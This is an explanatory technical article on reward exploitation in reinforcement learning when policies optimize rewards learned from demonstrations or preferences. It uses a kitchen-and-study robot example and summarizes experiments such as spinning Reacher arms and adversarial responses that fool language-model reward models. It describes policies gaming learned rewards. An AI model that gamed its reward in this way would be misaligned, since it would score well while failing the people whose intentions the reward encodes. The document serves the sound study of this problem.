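# Reward exploitation when policies are optimized against rewards learned from fixed data

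## Fitting a reward to fixed data and then optimizing it

Reward exploitation is a failure in machine learning in which a system earns a high score on a learned measure of success through behavior that the people who supplied the data for that measure would reject. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Specifying that reward is often hard. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of inserting a peg using only camera images, a simple task whose reward function is already non-trivial. Most real tasks need far more complex reward functions, especially when they involve people, so researchers often infer the reward from data. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the data are demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task well. In preference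 learning, they are judgments about which of two behaviors is better.

A learning algorithm first fits a reward function (the learned reward) to the data, and a second algorithm then searches for the behavior that scores highest on it. The data cover only some situations, but the search can select high-scoring behavior that leads to others. The learned reward can therefore agree with the true reward (what the people supplying the data care about) on everything in the data and still differ greatly from it on the behavior that the search returns.

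### A robot in two rooms

Most of this research uses Markov decision processes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition: a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

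In a simple example, a robot looks after a kitchen and a study. The state is the room the robot is in, and at each step the robot can mop or go through the door to the other room. Its owner wants a clean kitchen but keeps papers all over the study floor, so the true reward is 1 for mopping the kitchen, −1 for mopping the study and 0 for going through the door. The robot starts in the kitchen, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

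A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the way:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

A robot that mops the kitchen forever has a true return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the highest any policy can achieve. A robot that goes straight to the study and mops there has a true return of −9, so its regret, the best achievable true return minus its own, is 19.

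The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$$

The kitchen policy puts all of its weight on mopping the kitchen, while the study policy puts 0.1 on going through the kitchen door and 0.9 on mopping the study. A policy's return is the sum of each pair's weight times its reward, divided by $1-\gamma$, so it depends only on where the policy spends its time and what the reward is there. The weights also show how far a policy departs from the data. The concentrability coefficient, for instance, is the largest ratio of a policy's weight on a pair to that pair's weight in the data.

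A second way to compare policies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is zero when the two are identical and infinite when $P$ allows an outcome that $Q$ rules out. Suppose a reference policy mops the kitchen 90% of the time and leaves 10% of the time, while a new policy does each 50% of the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is then about 0.51. Training methods often limit the average of this divergence over the states the policy visits, so that the policy changes only a little at a time.

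### Two ways of fitting a reward

For demonstrations, a standard method is maximum-entropy IRL. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, give its objective, which comes to this when the averages are written out as sums over state-action pairs:

$$\min_{r} \Big[ \max_{\pi} \Big( \sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi) \Big) - \sum_{s,a} \rho^{E}(s,a)\, r(s,a) + \psi(r) \Big]$$

For any candidate reward $r$, the inner maximization finds the policy with the highest sum of average reward and an entropy bonus. The bonus is $H(\pi)$, the randomness of the policy's choices, weighted by $\alpha$. The next term subtracts the average reward of the demonstrator, whose occupancy measure is $\rho^E$. The result is the margin by which the best policy beats the demonstrator, and the outer minimization looks for a reward that makes this margin small. The last term, $\psi(r)$, is a regularizer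 that limits overfitting by penalizing some reward functions more than others. On the entropy bonus, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that the distribution with the highest entropy involves the fewest assumptions beyond what the data require.

Suppose the robot's reward is fitted without the entropy bonus or the regularizer, and the owner demonstrates only mopping the kitchen. A candidate reward of 1 for mopping the kitchen and 2 for mopping the study fits badly because the study policy averages 1.8 on it, while the demonstrator averages only 1. Lowering the study's reward to about 1.11 closes this gap, and every lower value fits equally well, including both +1 and the owner's own value of −1.

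An equivalent description uses probability. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, and picks the reward that makes the demonstrated trajectories most probable. This is the same as minimizing the KL divergence of the demonstrator's trajectory distribution from the one the reward implies.

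In an ideal case this procedure leaves no room for exploitation. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used the same objective with costs in place of rewards, which flips the signs. They proved that if the regularizer is constant and the demonstrator's occupancy measure is known exactly, then learning a reward and running reinforcement learning on it yields a policy with exactly that occupancy measure. But real demonstrations are a finite sample, and in a large environment they omit most state-action pairs. Exact matching would forbid the policy from visiting any of these pairs, even those missing only because the sample is limited. Practical methods relax the match, and then the reward of the missing pairs depends on the regularizer and on how the fitted function generalizes. The inner maximization also depends on where each action leads. An algorithm with free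 access to the environment can find this out by trying actions, but one with only a log of kitchen mopping has to guess what happens if the policy leaves the kitchen.

For preferences, the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two short clips of behavior, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and modeled the probability that a person prefers the first as

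$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the learned reward. Only the difference between the two totals matters. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins. Fitting means adjusting $\hat{r}$ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, by minimizing the cross-entropy loss. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human error does not vanish even when one clip is far better.

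The formula is still in use. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on automated vehicles, applies it to whole trajectories, with annotators choosing the drive they find more ethically appropriate. Like demonstrations, comparisons don't constrain the reward in situations they leave out. If the robot's owner compares only clips filmed in the kitchen, the loss contains no term for the study, but a neural network fitted to those comparisons will still output a reward value for mopping there.

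### Many rewards explain the same behavior

IRL has had this difficulty from the start. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), began by characterizing the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another member: 0 for whatever the expert does and −1 for everything else. More data of the same kind may not resolve the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected even with infinite data. One is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each move from $s$ to $s'$, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. If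 $\Phi$ is 5 in the study and 0 in the kitchen, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot gets a bonus of 4.5 for entering the study, loses 0.5 for every step it stays and loses 5 on leaving. Over any trajectory that starts in the kitchen, the discounted total of these changes is zero, so no demonstration can reveal them. Maximum-entropy IRL excludes the all-zero reward when the demonstrator acts with any purpose, because the highest-entropy policy under that reward picks its actions at random, but it does not exclude potential shaping.

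Ambiguity by itself does no harm if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues found that this holds for most kinds of data when the goal is an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data. Their result assumes unlimited data and people who behave exactly as the fitting method supposes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behavior will be free of error, and there are proofs that behavior alone doesn't determine a person's values when the algorithm must also learn that model. With finite data and an approximate model, the choice among rewards that fit about equally well matters a great deal, because the policy will be optimized for the chosen reward.

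### Frozen rewards and moving rewards

Experiments on reward exploitation differ in whether the reward keeps changing during training and in where the policy gets its experience. Results from one setup may not hold in another, and the literature does not always distinguish between the setups.

In one arrangement, the learned reward is frozen, so it is no longer updated, and the policy trains by acting freely in the real environment or a simulator. Suppose the fitted function gives the robot 2 points for mopping the study, and during training the robot goes in, mops and collects them. Its learned return is 18, against 10 for the behavior the owner demonstrated, and its true return is −9. Because the robot trains in the actual rooms, none of the loss comes from errors about where the door leads, and all of it comes from the reward. This arrangement is therefore the cleanest test of a learned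 reward. Experiments that plot a rising learned score against a falling true score mostly use it, including those in which a language model writes new text and a frozen reward model scores it. Most studies of rewards that rely on correlated features also use it, as do most studies of whether a reward's accuracy on held-out data predicts how well the resulting policy performs.

Christiano and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind in 2017 to check their own method. They gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training, using synthetic comparisons computed from the game's real score, and then continued training the policy. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. They attributed this to a shift in the distribution of states and actions the policy visits as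 it learns, which means a reward fitted to early behavior captures only part of the true reward.

A frozen reward can also be used to train a policy that never interacts with its environment. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a static dataset produced beforehand by some behavior policy, human or artificial. Levine and colleagues give the example of health care, where a partly trained policy cannot try out treatments on patients but hospitals have records of past treatments. In this setting, the reward may be wrong about how good an outcome is, and the algorithm may also be wrong about what an action leads to. More records from the same source do not fix the second error because, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, they still leave out actions that the behavior policy never takes.

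Such errors can also build up over time. Levine and colleagues recount a result that a policy trained to copy labeled expert actions, with error rate $\epsilon$ on the training states, may make a number of mistakes that grows with $H^2\epsilon$ over $H$ steps. This is because one mistake can lead to states where the error rate no longer holds. If the expert also labels the states the policy reaches, the number grows only with $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, these terms are 100 and 1.

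Coverage conditions, guarantees for pessimistic algorithms (which choose a policy by a cautious estimate of its value), and experiments in which a policy does well despite a wrong reward all belong mainly to this offline setting. Diagnosing a bad policy is harder here than under free practice. A good policy is also weaker evidence that the reward is right, because a robot that learned only from kitchen records may never find the points that a faulty reward gives in the study. Penalties that keep a policy close to demonstrated behavior are used in both settings.

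In the remaining arrangement, the reward changes along with the policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the usual loop for learning from preferences. The current policy produces trajectories, a person or a program standing in for one compares pairs of them, the algorithm refits the reward to all comparisons so far, and the policy trains on the new reward before the cycle repeats. The owner would soon see a clip of the robot mopping the study and vote against it. The drawback is that the reward shifts during training, which *B-Pref* (2021) lists as a caveat. Evidence about collecting new feedback comes from this loop.

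A learned reward can also be updated without new human input. Ho and Ermon's method alternates between updating the policy and updating a function that distinguishes the policy's behavior from the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues also alternate between updating the policy and the reward, but they use a fixed dataset and a learned model of the environment. Their method lowers the reward of state-action pairs in simulated runs and raises it on well-supported data. If the demonstrations for a cleaning robot never include a certain room, the method cannot tell whether the owner wants that room left alone or would have liked it cleaned but never got around to demonstrating it. Methods that lower learned rewards where data are thin often work without new human input, so their results provide little evidence about what new human judgments would add.

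### Two neighboring failures

Optimizing a badly hand-written reward produces very similar behavior. Christiano and colleagues imagine a designer who wants a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg and writes a simple reward function of its sensor readings. Optimizing that function will often produce a high reward without the behavior the designer wanted. The search works as it does in reward exploitation, but here the error is in a rule that a programmer can read and correct. The errors of a fitted reward depend on its training data and on how it generalizes from them, so the remedies have to address data and coverage.

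The other related failure is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy pursues the wrong goal although its training reward was correct. If the robot is trained on the true reward in houses where the kitchen is always on the left, it may turn left in a mirrored house and mop the study, because it learned "go left" instead of "clean the kitchen". Scoring the bad behavior with the training reward distinguishes the two failures. That reward gives −1 for every step of mopping in the mirrored house, but under reward exploitation it gives the bad behavior a high score, so the training algorithm does not correct it.

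## What a learned reward says about states missing from its data

Reward extrapolation error is a learned reward function's error on states and actions missing from its data. Yue and colleagues use the term for offline IRL and attribute the error to demonstrations that cover only some states and a reward function flexible enough to fit those demonstrations in many ways. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which presents a newer offline IRL method, still lists generalization beyond the data among the main challenges.

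### Where the missing rewards come from

When the robot's owner compares only clips from the kitchen, the loss has no terms for the study. So if the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, training leaves the entry for mopping the study at its initial value.

A neural network computes all of its rewards from shared weights, so training on the kitchen also changes the reward in the study. The change depends on how the programmer describes the two rooms to the network. If the input has one number for the room and another for the action, raising the reward for mopping the kitchen will tend to raise it for mopping anywhere. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a deliberate choice. No one can observe the reward of every state in a large environment, so researchers require states with similar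 features to have similar rewards.

Another common input is a one-hot vector, which has one entry per state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 everywhere else. This encoding gives the network no information about which states are alike. The entry for a state that never occurs in the data is always 0 during training, so the weights attached to it receive no updates and keep their random starting values. Training changes the later layers, which then turn those random values into a reward for the unseen state.

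The starting point also affects reward models built from large language models. Developers usually build a reward model, which scores written responses, by training an existing language model further on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same preference data and settings. They then scored every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement and freedom relatively higher, and the Gemma versions did the same for words about love and relationships. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With roughly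 100,000 pairs or more, the gap between Llama and Gemma became small, but a third starting point, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Such one-word answers are probably rare in the preference data, which would explain why the starting point influences their scores so much, but Christian and colleagues did not measure how often they occur.

Logic alone justifies some caution about actions missing from the data. Lazzati and colleagues consider a dataset from a single expert who always takes the same action in a given state, with no information about where other actions lead. They prove that if a reward rates another action above the expert's in that state, the data can't guarantee that the reward fits the expert. For example, if the expert always mops the kitchen, a learned reward that favors leaving the kitchen instead might be right, but the demonstrations can't establish that it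 is.

### How a search turns random errors into a systematic one

Errors that are random across states might seem harmless, since positive and negative ones cancel on average. They stop canceling once an optimizer chooses among the states. Take $n$ unvisited states whose true reward is 0, and let the learned reward of each be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. A person who picks a state without looking at the learned reward gets an average error of zero. An optimizer picks the state with the highest learned reward, which is also the state with the largest positive error. The probability that this highest value is at most $m$ is the probability that all $n$ draws are:

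$$\Pr(\max \le m) = \Phi(m/\sigma)^n$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $x$. The probability reaches one half at $m = 0$ with one state, but only at about $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000 states. The average of the highest learned reward is about $1.5\sigma$ among 10 states, $2.5\sigma$ among 100 and $3.2\sigma$ among 1,000, although the true reward is 0 in every state. This average never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so it grows slowly, but $n$ can be very large. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million states, for which the average is about $4.9\sigma$.

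Whether this changes the policy depends on how the learned rewards of unvisited states compare with the reward for the demonstrated behavior. Suppose the demonstrated behavior receives a reward of 1 per step, the learned reward is accurate there, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If the policy can reach any unvisited state and stay in it, and loses negligible reward on the way, it will leave the demonstrated behavior whenever at least one unvisited state has a learned reward above 1. The chance of this is about 21% with 10 unvisited states, 90% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000, even though the learned reward fits the data equally well in all three cases.

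Errors in the learned reward do more harm when a policy stays in one state, because it receives the same error at every step. When a policy passes through many states, positive and negative errors partly cancel. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1.25 at each step adds 12.5 to the learned return.

A real network's errors are correlated because similar inputs get similar outputs. This correlation means there are effectively fewer independent draws, which lowers the expected maximum. It can also produce a region of high scores, which is easier for a policy to find than a single high-scoring state.

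### The two-room experiment

McKinney, Duan and colleagues produced this failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using an environment small enough to display the reward of every state. Their "stay inside" task uses a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms by a wall with a gap two cells wide. True rewards range from −1 to +10, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inside room. A program standing in for a person compared 30-step clips 2,500 times, choosing probabilistically according to the true reward. The clips came from the sampler, a policy trained alongside the learned reward. The sampler typically stayed inside, so the clips often covered the outside room poorly. The reward network received one-hot inputs.

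McKinney and colleagues then froze the reward and computed a new policy, the relearner, from scratch. The grid was small enough that they could solve for this policy directly, so its failures come from the reward and not from a weak training algorithm. They repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds. With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, but almost as many did substantially worse and earned close to nothing. In the example they show, the network assigns spuriously high rewards to cells in the outside room. When such a reward exceeds everything available inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go outside.

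They also tried an ensemble of five reward networks, each trained on its own resampled version of the data, and used the average of their normalized outputs as the reward. All relearners then did at least as well as their samplers, whose own performance hardly changed. The calculation above suggests why. Averaging five independent errors cuts their standard deviation from $\sigma$ to about $0.45\sigma$, so the highest learned reward among 100 unvisited states falls from $2.5\sigma$ to about $1.1\sigma$. The inside room keeps its reward because the networks give similar outputs there. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between networks, so the ensemble's reward is just as wrong if all five generalize to the outside room in the same wrong way.

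### Why a reward can correct itself during training

The sampler in this experiment did well on a reward that later misled other policies, and something similar happens in IRL. Wulfmeier and colleagues give the derivative that maximum-entropy IRL uses to adjust the reward of a state $s$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(s)} = \mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the log-probability of the demonstrations, which training tries to increase. $\mu_D(s)$ is how often the demonstrator visits $s$, and $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]$ is how often a policy for the current reward is expected to visit it. The algorithm computes this policy and its expected visits, adjusts the reward and repeats. Each update raises the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy and lowers it where the policy goes more often. If an extrapolation error draws the policy to a state that the demonstrator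 avoids, the next update lowers the reward there.

The robot shows both the correction and its limit. Let the learned reward be 1 for mopping the kitchen, 0 for the kitchen door and 2 for mopping the study, and leave out the entropy bonus and the regularizer. The best policy goes to the study. Its occupancy measure is 0.1 on the door and 0.9 on mopping the study, while the demonstrator's is 1 on mopping the kitchen. An update with step size 0.5 changes the rewards as follows:

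| Action | Demonstrator's share minus policy's share | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the kitchen | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Go through the kitchen door | −0.1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mop the study | −0.9 | 2 | 1.55 |

Mopping the kitchen now has a learned return of 15, compared with about 13.9 for going to the study. The robot therefore goes back to the kitchen and matches the demonstrations exactly, so the updates stop. Mopping the study still has a learned reward of 1.55, far above its true reward of −1. Suppose the owner freezes this reward and uses it to train a second robot that starts in the study. Mopping there has a learned return of 15.5, compared with 13.5 for returning to the kitchen if the study door has a reward of 0. The second robot mops the papers forever, for a true return of −10. An entropy bonus would have made the first robot enter the study occasionally, which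 would have lowered the learned reward there further, but more slowly as the visits became rarer.

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes this process differently. It proves that one form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates examples and another learns to tell them from real data. The reward acts as the second network, and training adjusts it in response to the policy's current behavior.

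In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested the reward left when that process ends. They ran a modern IRL method on simulated walking robots with 100 expert trajectories, then trained new policies on the final reward in the same environments. In Ant, a four-legged robot, the new policy's true return was negative. In the others, it stopped improving well short of the expert. Sapora and colleagues attribute this to how newer methods save time. Classical IRL finds the best policy for each candidate reward before adjusting the reward. Newer methods improve the policy only slightly between adjustments, so the final reward has been used only to train a policy that was already nearly finished. New policies did significantly better when the researchers kept the trajectories of all earlier policies for training the reward, averaged several rewards and occasionally restarted the policy.

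*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) found the same gap on a robot task, with a reward for how the robot should move. IRL trained its own agent successfully, but the final reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true reward and could not train a new agent on the same task and target. In *f-IRL* (2020), however, new agents trained from scratch on fixed rewards came close to the expert, whether the rewards were learned with f-IRL or maximum-entropy IRL. Each reward was learned from a single expert trajectory. The outcome evidently depends on the method and the task, and a good policy at the end of IRL isn't enough to show that the learned reward will work for another agent.

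Training the first agent for longer can even make the learned reward worse for training new agents. McKinney and colleagues found this in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for large actions. They kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the first agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward. With more training, the first agent earned higher true returns, but the new agents trained on its learned reward earned lower ones.

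They hypothesize that a well-trained sampler supplies mostly clips of good running. In example datasets, the clips from the 8-million-step budget cluster at high true rewards, while those from the 1-million-step budget cover the whole range. A reward fitted mostly to good running would give a new agent, which starts out flailing, poor guidance on how to improve. This would be an extrapolation error without a spurious peak. The researchers did not test the hypothesis by changing the mix of clips directly, and a smaller grid task showed no such decline. They caution that more complex tasks may behave differently.

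The correction also weakens without an environment, because an offline method has to predict where the current policy goes. If it wrongly predicts that the kitchen door leads back into the kitchen, it never predicts a visit to the study and never lowers the reward there. This is why methods such as CLARE and *SR-Reward* (2025) lower rewards where the data gives little support.

### Extrapolation errors in values

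Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem even when every recorded reward is correct. Many algorithms learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They fit it to targets of the form

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the next state. Suppose the robot's log contains correct rewards for kitchen mopping and one trip through the door, but no mopping in the study. If the value function happens to put mopping the study at 20, the target for using the door is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. That beats the 10 available from mopping the kitchen, so the robot leaves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that the maximization selects an optimistic error and the targets then carry it back to earlier states.

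Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They proved that Q-learning with a table of values, trained on a fixed dataset, converges to the best policy for a modified environment where any action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its value in the table before training.

The damage also appeared in two experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the first, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The agent that didn't choose the actions did much worse in every trial. In the second, an agent learned from a million steps of a trained expert. It soon preferred actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

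Fujimoto and colleagues note that the same optimism can be useful to an agent that acts in the environment. It tries the overrated action, observes a disappointing result and lowers its estimate. With a frozen learned reward, this experience corrects only the value function, since the frozen function pays the same mistaken reward at every visit. The arrangements therefore differ in which errors training can correct:

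| Arrangement | Errors in the reward | Errors in the values |
|---|---|---|
| IRL with live interaction | Shrink where the policy goes | Shrink with experience |
| Frozen learned reward, free practice | Remain | Shrink with experience |
| Fixed log with true rewards | None | Remain |
| Fixed log with a frozen learned reward | Remain | Remain |

### What learned rewards respond to

So far the learned rewards for missing states have looked like noise, but a network can also apply a definite rule that is wrong outside the data. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such rules in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They made learning unusually easy by training their networks directly on the true reward of each step taken by an expert policy. In one task, an agent moves through an 11-by-11 image toward a goal block in either the top left or bottom right corner. The agent earns 1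 for covering the block and 0 otherwise.

They computed how strongly the output changes with each pixel. The network depended mainly on the image after a move and hardly at all on the image before it, although the true rule needs the earlier image to locate the goal. They guessed that the network had learned to output 1 when no goal block is visible and 0 when one is. This matches the true rule in the training data, because the agent hides the block by standing on it. Tests on handmade images supported the guess. The network output nearly 1 with the goal removed, nearly 0 with two goals and the agent on one of them, and a strongly negative number with many goals.

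A policy trained on this reward in a version of the environment with two goals still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The network output about 0 when the agent stood on a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so standing on a goal still earned the most learned reward. Michaud and colleagues describe a case where the learned reward would fail. If touching an object deleted every goal block, a policy trained on the learned reward would go to that object and get a true return of zero. An ensemble would probably not help here, since every member could learn the same rule from the same images.

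In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network depended on the ball. Hiding the score made Seaquest's predicted rewards much noisier and left Breakout's unchanged. The returns of trained policies don't follow this pattern:

| Game | Score display | Return with true reward | Return with learned reward |
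|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Breakout's learned reward depended on a sensible feature, but policies optimized against it reached only 39% of the true-reward return with the score shown and 35% with it hidden. For Seaquest, the figures were 41% and 58%. Examining what a learned reward responds to can reveal a wrong rule, but it does not predict how much harm the rule will do.

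### Reward models on unfamiliar text and video

Recent measurements suggest that unfamiliar inputs alone need not cause large errors. *SoliReward* (2025) tested a reward model for generated video on clips from newer video generators. Its accuracy in judging physical plausibility and deformation was 78.48% on held-out data similar to its training data and 80.08% on the new clips. However, those clips had not been selected for scoring well on this reward model, as an optimizer's outputs would be.

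For very short answers, researchers can search every possibility. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token response, about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens per model. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, one small model gave its highest scores mostly to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", so what an exhaustive search finds isn't always nonsense. They also found that models with similar training differed greatly, that frequent tokens received inflated scores, and that words naming some identity groups received very low scores. They suggest that training against harmful content may have accidentally caused the low scores.

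A learned reward has far more opportunities to be wrong when responses are longer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. Over 80% of attempts succeeded against three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. The high-scoring responses included text without punctuation and text with random passages in the middle.

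Ordinary optimization finds such responses less often. In a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times as long as it took to reach its best quality. The policy produced successful attacks on about 8% of test prompts, while the targeted search succeeded on all of them. They also compared two reward models differing only in random seed. On ordinary responses, the size of the models' disagreement was almost uncorrelated with true quality (−0.05). On responses from the targeted search, the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreement went with lower quality.

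## Rewards that follow features correlated with good behavior

A learned reward can also be wrong about things that the data cover well. For example, if floors in the data get wetter whenever they get cleaner, a reward function can fit every label by rewarding wetness. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this reward misidentification. The learned reward has a low test error but produces poor behavior when a policy is optimized against it.

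Extrapolation error comes from gaps in the data, whereas misidentification occurs when the network learns a real pattern in the data that isn't the one the owner cares about. The two often occur together, because the wrong pattern usually does damage only once the policy moves outside the data. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because averaging several networks does little against a pattern that all of them learn.

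### Two features that always move together

Suppose the robot's owner cares only about how much cleaner the kitchen floor gets at each step, $f_1$. The robot also records how much wetter the floor gets, $f_2$. Every recorded clip shows ordinary mopping, in which the two features are always equal. The learned reward is

$$\hat{r} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

On these clips the reward equals $(w_1 + w_2) f_1$, so the owner's comparisons determine only the sum of the weights. Suppose that sum is 1. The true weights are 1 and 0, but weights of 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1, give the same prediction for every comparison. Held-out clips from the same source can't be used to distinguish these rewards, no matter how many are collected.

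The training procedure determines how the weight is divided between the two features. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent updates them identically, and each ends at 0.5. If the wetness sensor used units that made its readings three times as large, its weight would end at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, and wetness would account for 90% of the learned reward.

With weights that sum to 1, the error of the learned reward is

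$$\hat{r} - f_1 = w_2 (f_2 - f_1)$$

This is zero throughout the data and grows with the gap between the features. Suppose the robot can pour water straight from its tank, which gives $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 5$. Mopping earns a learned reward of 1 per step and pouring earns $5w_2$, so the policy that maximizes learned reward pours whenever $w_2$ exceeds 0.2. With equal weights, it earns 2.5 per step and cleans nothing. The same wrong weight would be harmless if the robot could not wet the floor without cleaning it.

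Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but a few exceptions may not be enough to prevent the learned reward from following the wrong feature. If the wetter clip is also the cleaner one in 98% of comparisons, a reward that depends only on wetness still gets 98% of them right.

### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues found this kind of failure in three robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The researchers generated 324 trajectories of varying quality by running an expert policy and replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of trajectories using the true reward, producing 52,326 preferences. The reward network received all the information needed to compute the true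 reward.

They then froze the learned reward and trained a policy on it for a million steps. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward. The results are averages over three random seeds:

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Policy trained on | Learned return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
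| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the bad policy scores higher than the good one under the learned reward. Policy optimization therefore worked, and the error is in the reward.

The Reacher arm folds up and spins very fast. The learned reward correctly rates a test trajectory with a folded arm below one that reaches the target, but it rates folding and spinning above both. In Itch Scratching, the robot turns the last section of its arm in a circle while keeping the tip near the itch.

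In Feeding, the network learned the wrong function of the right feature. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward includes a distance penalty that contributes $-|d|$ along this axis, but the learned reward keeps rising with $d$. Most recorded trajectories approach from the front, where $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal. At $d = 0.3$, behind the mouth, the true term is −0.3 and the learned one is +0.3, so the policy pushes the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

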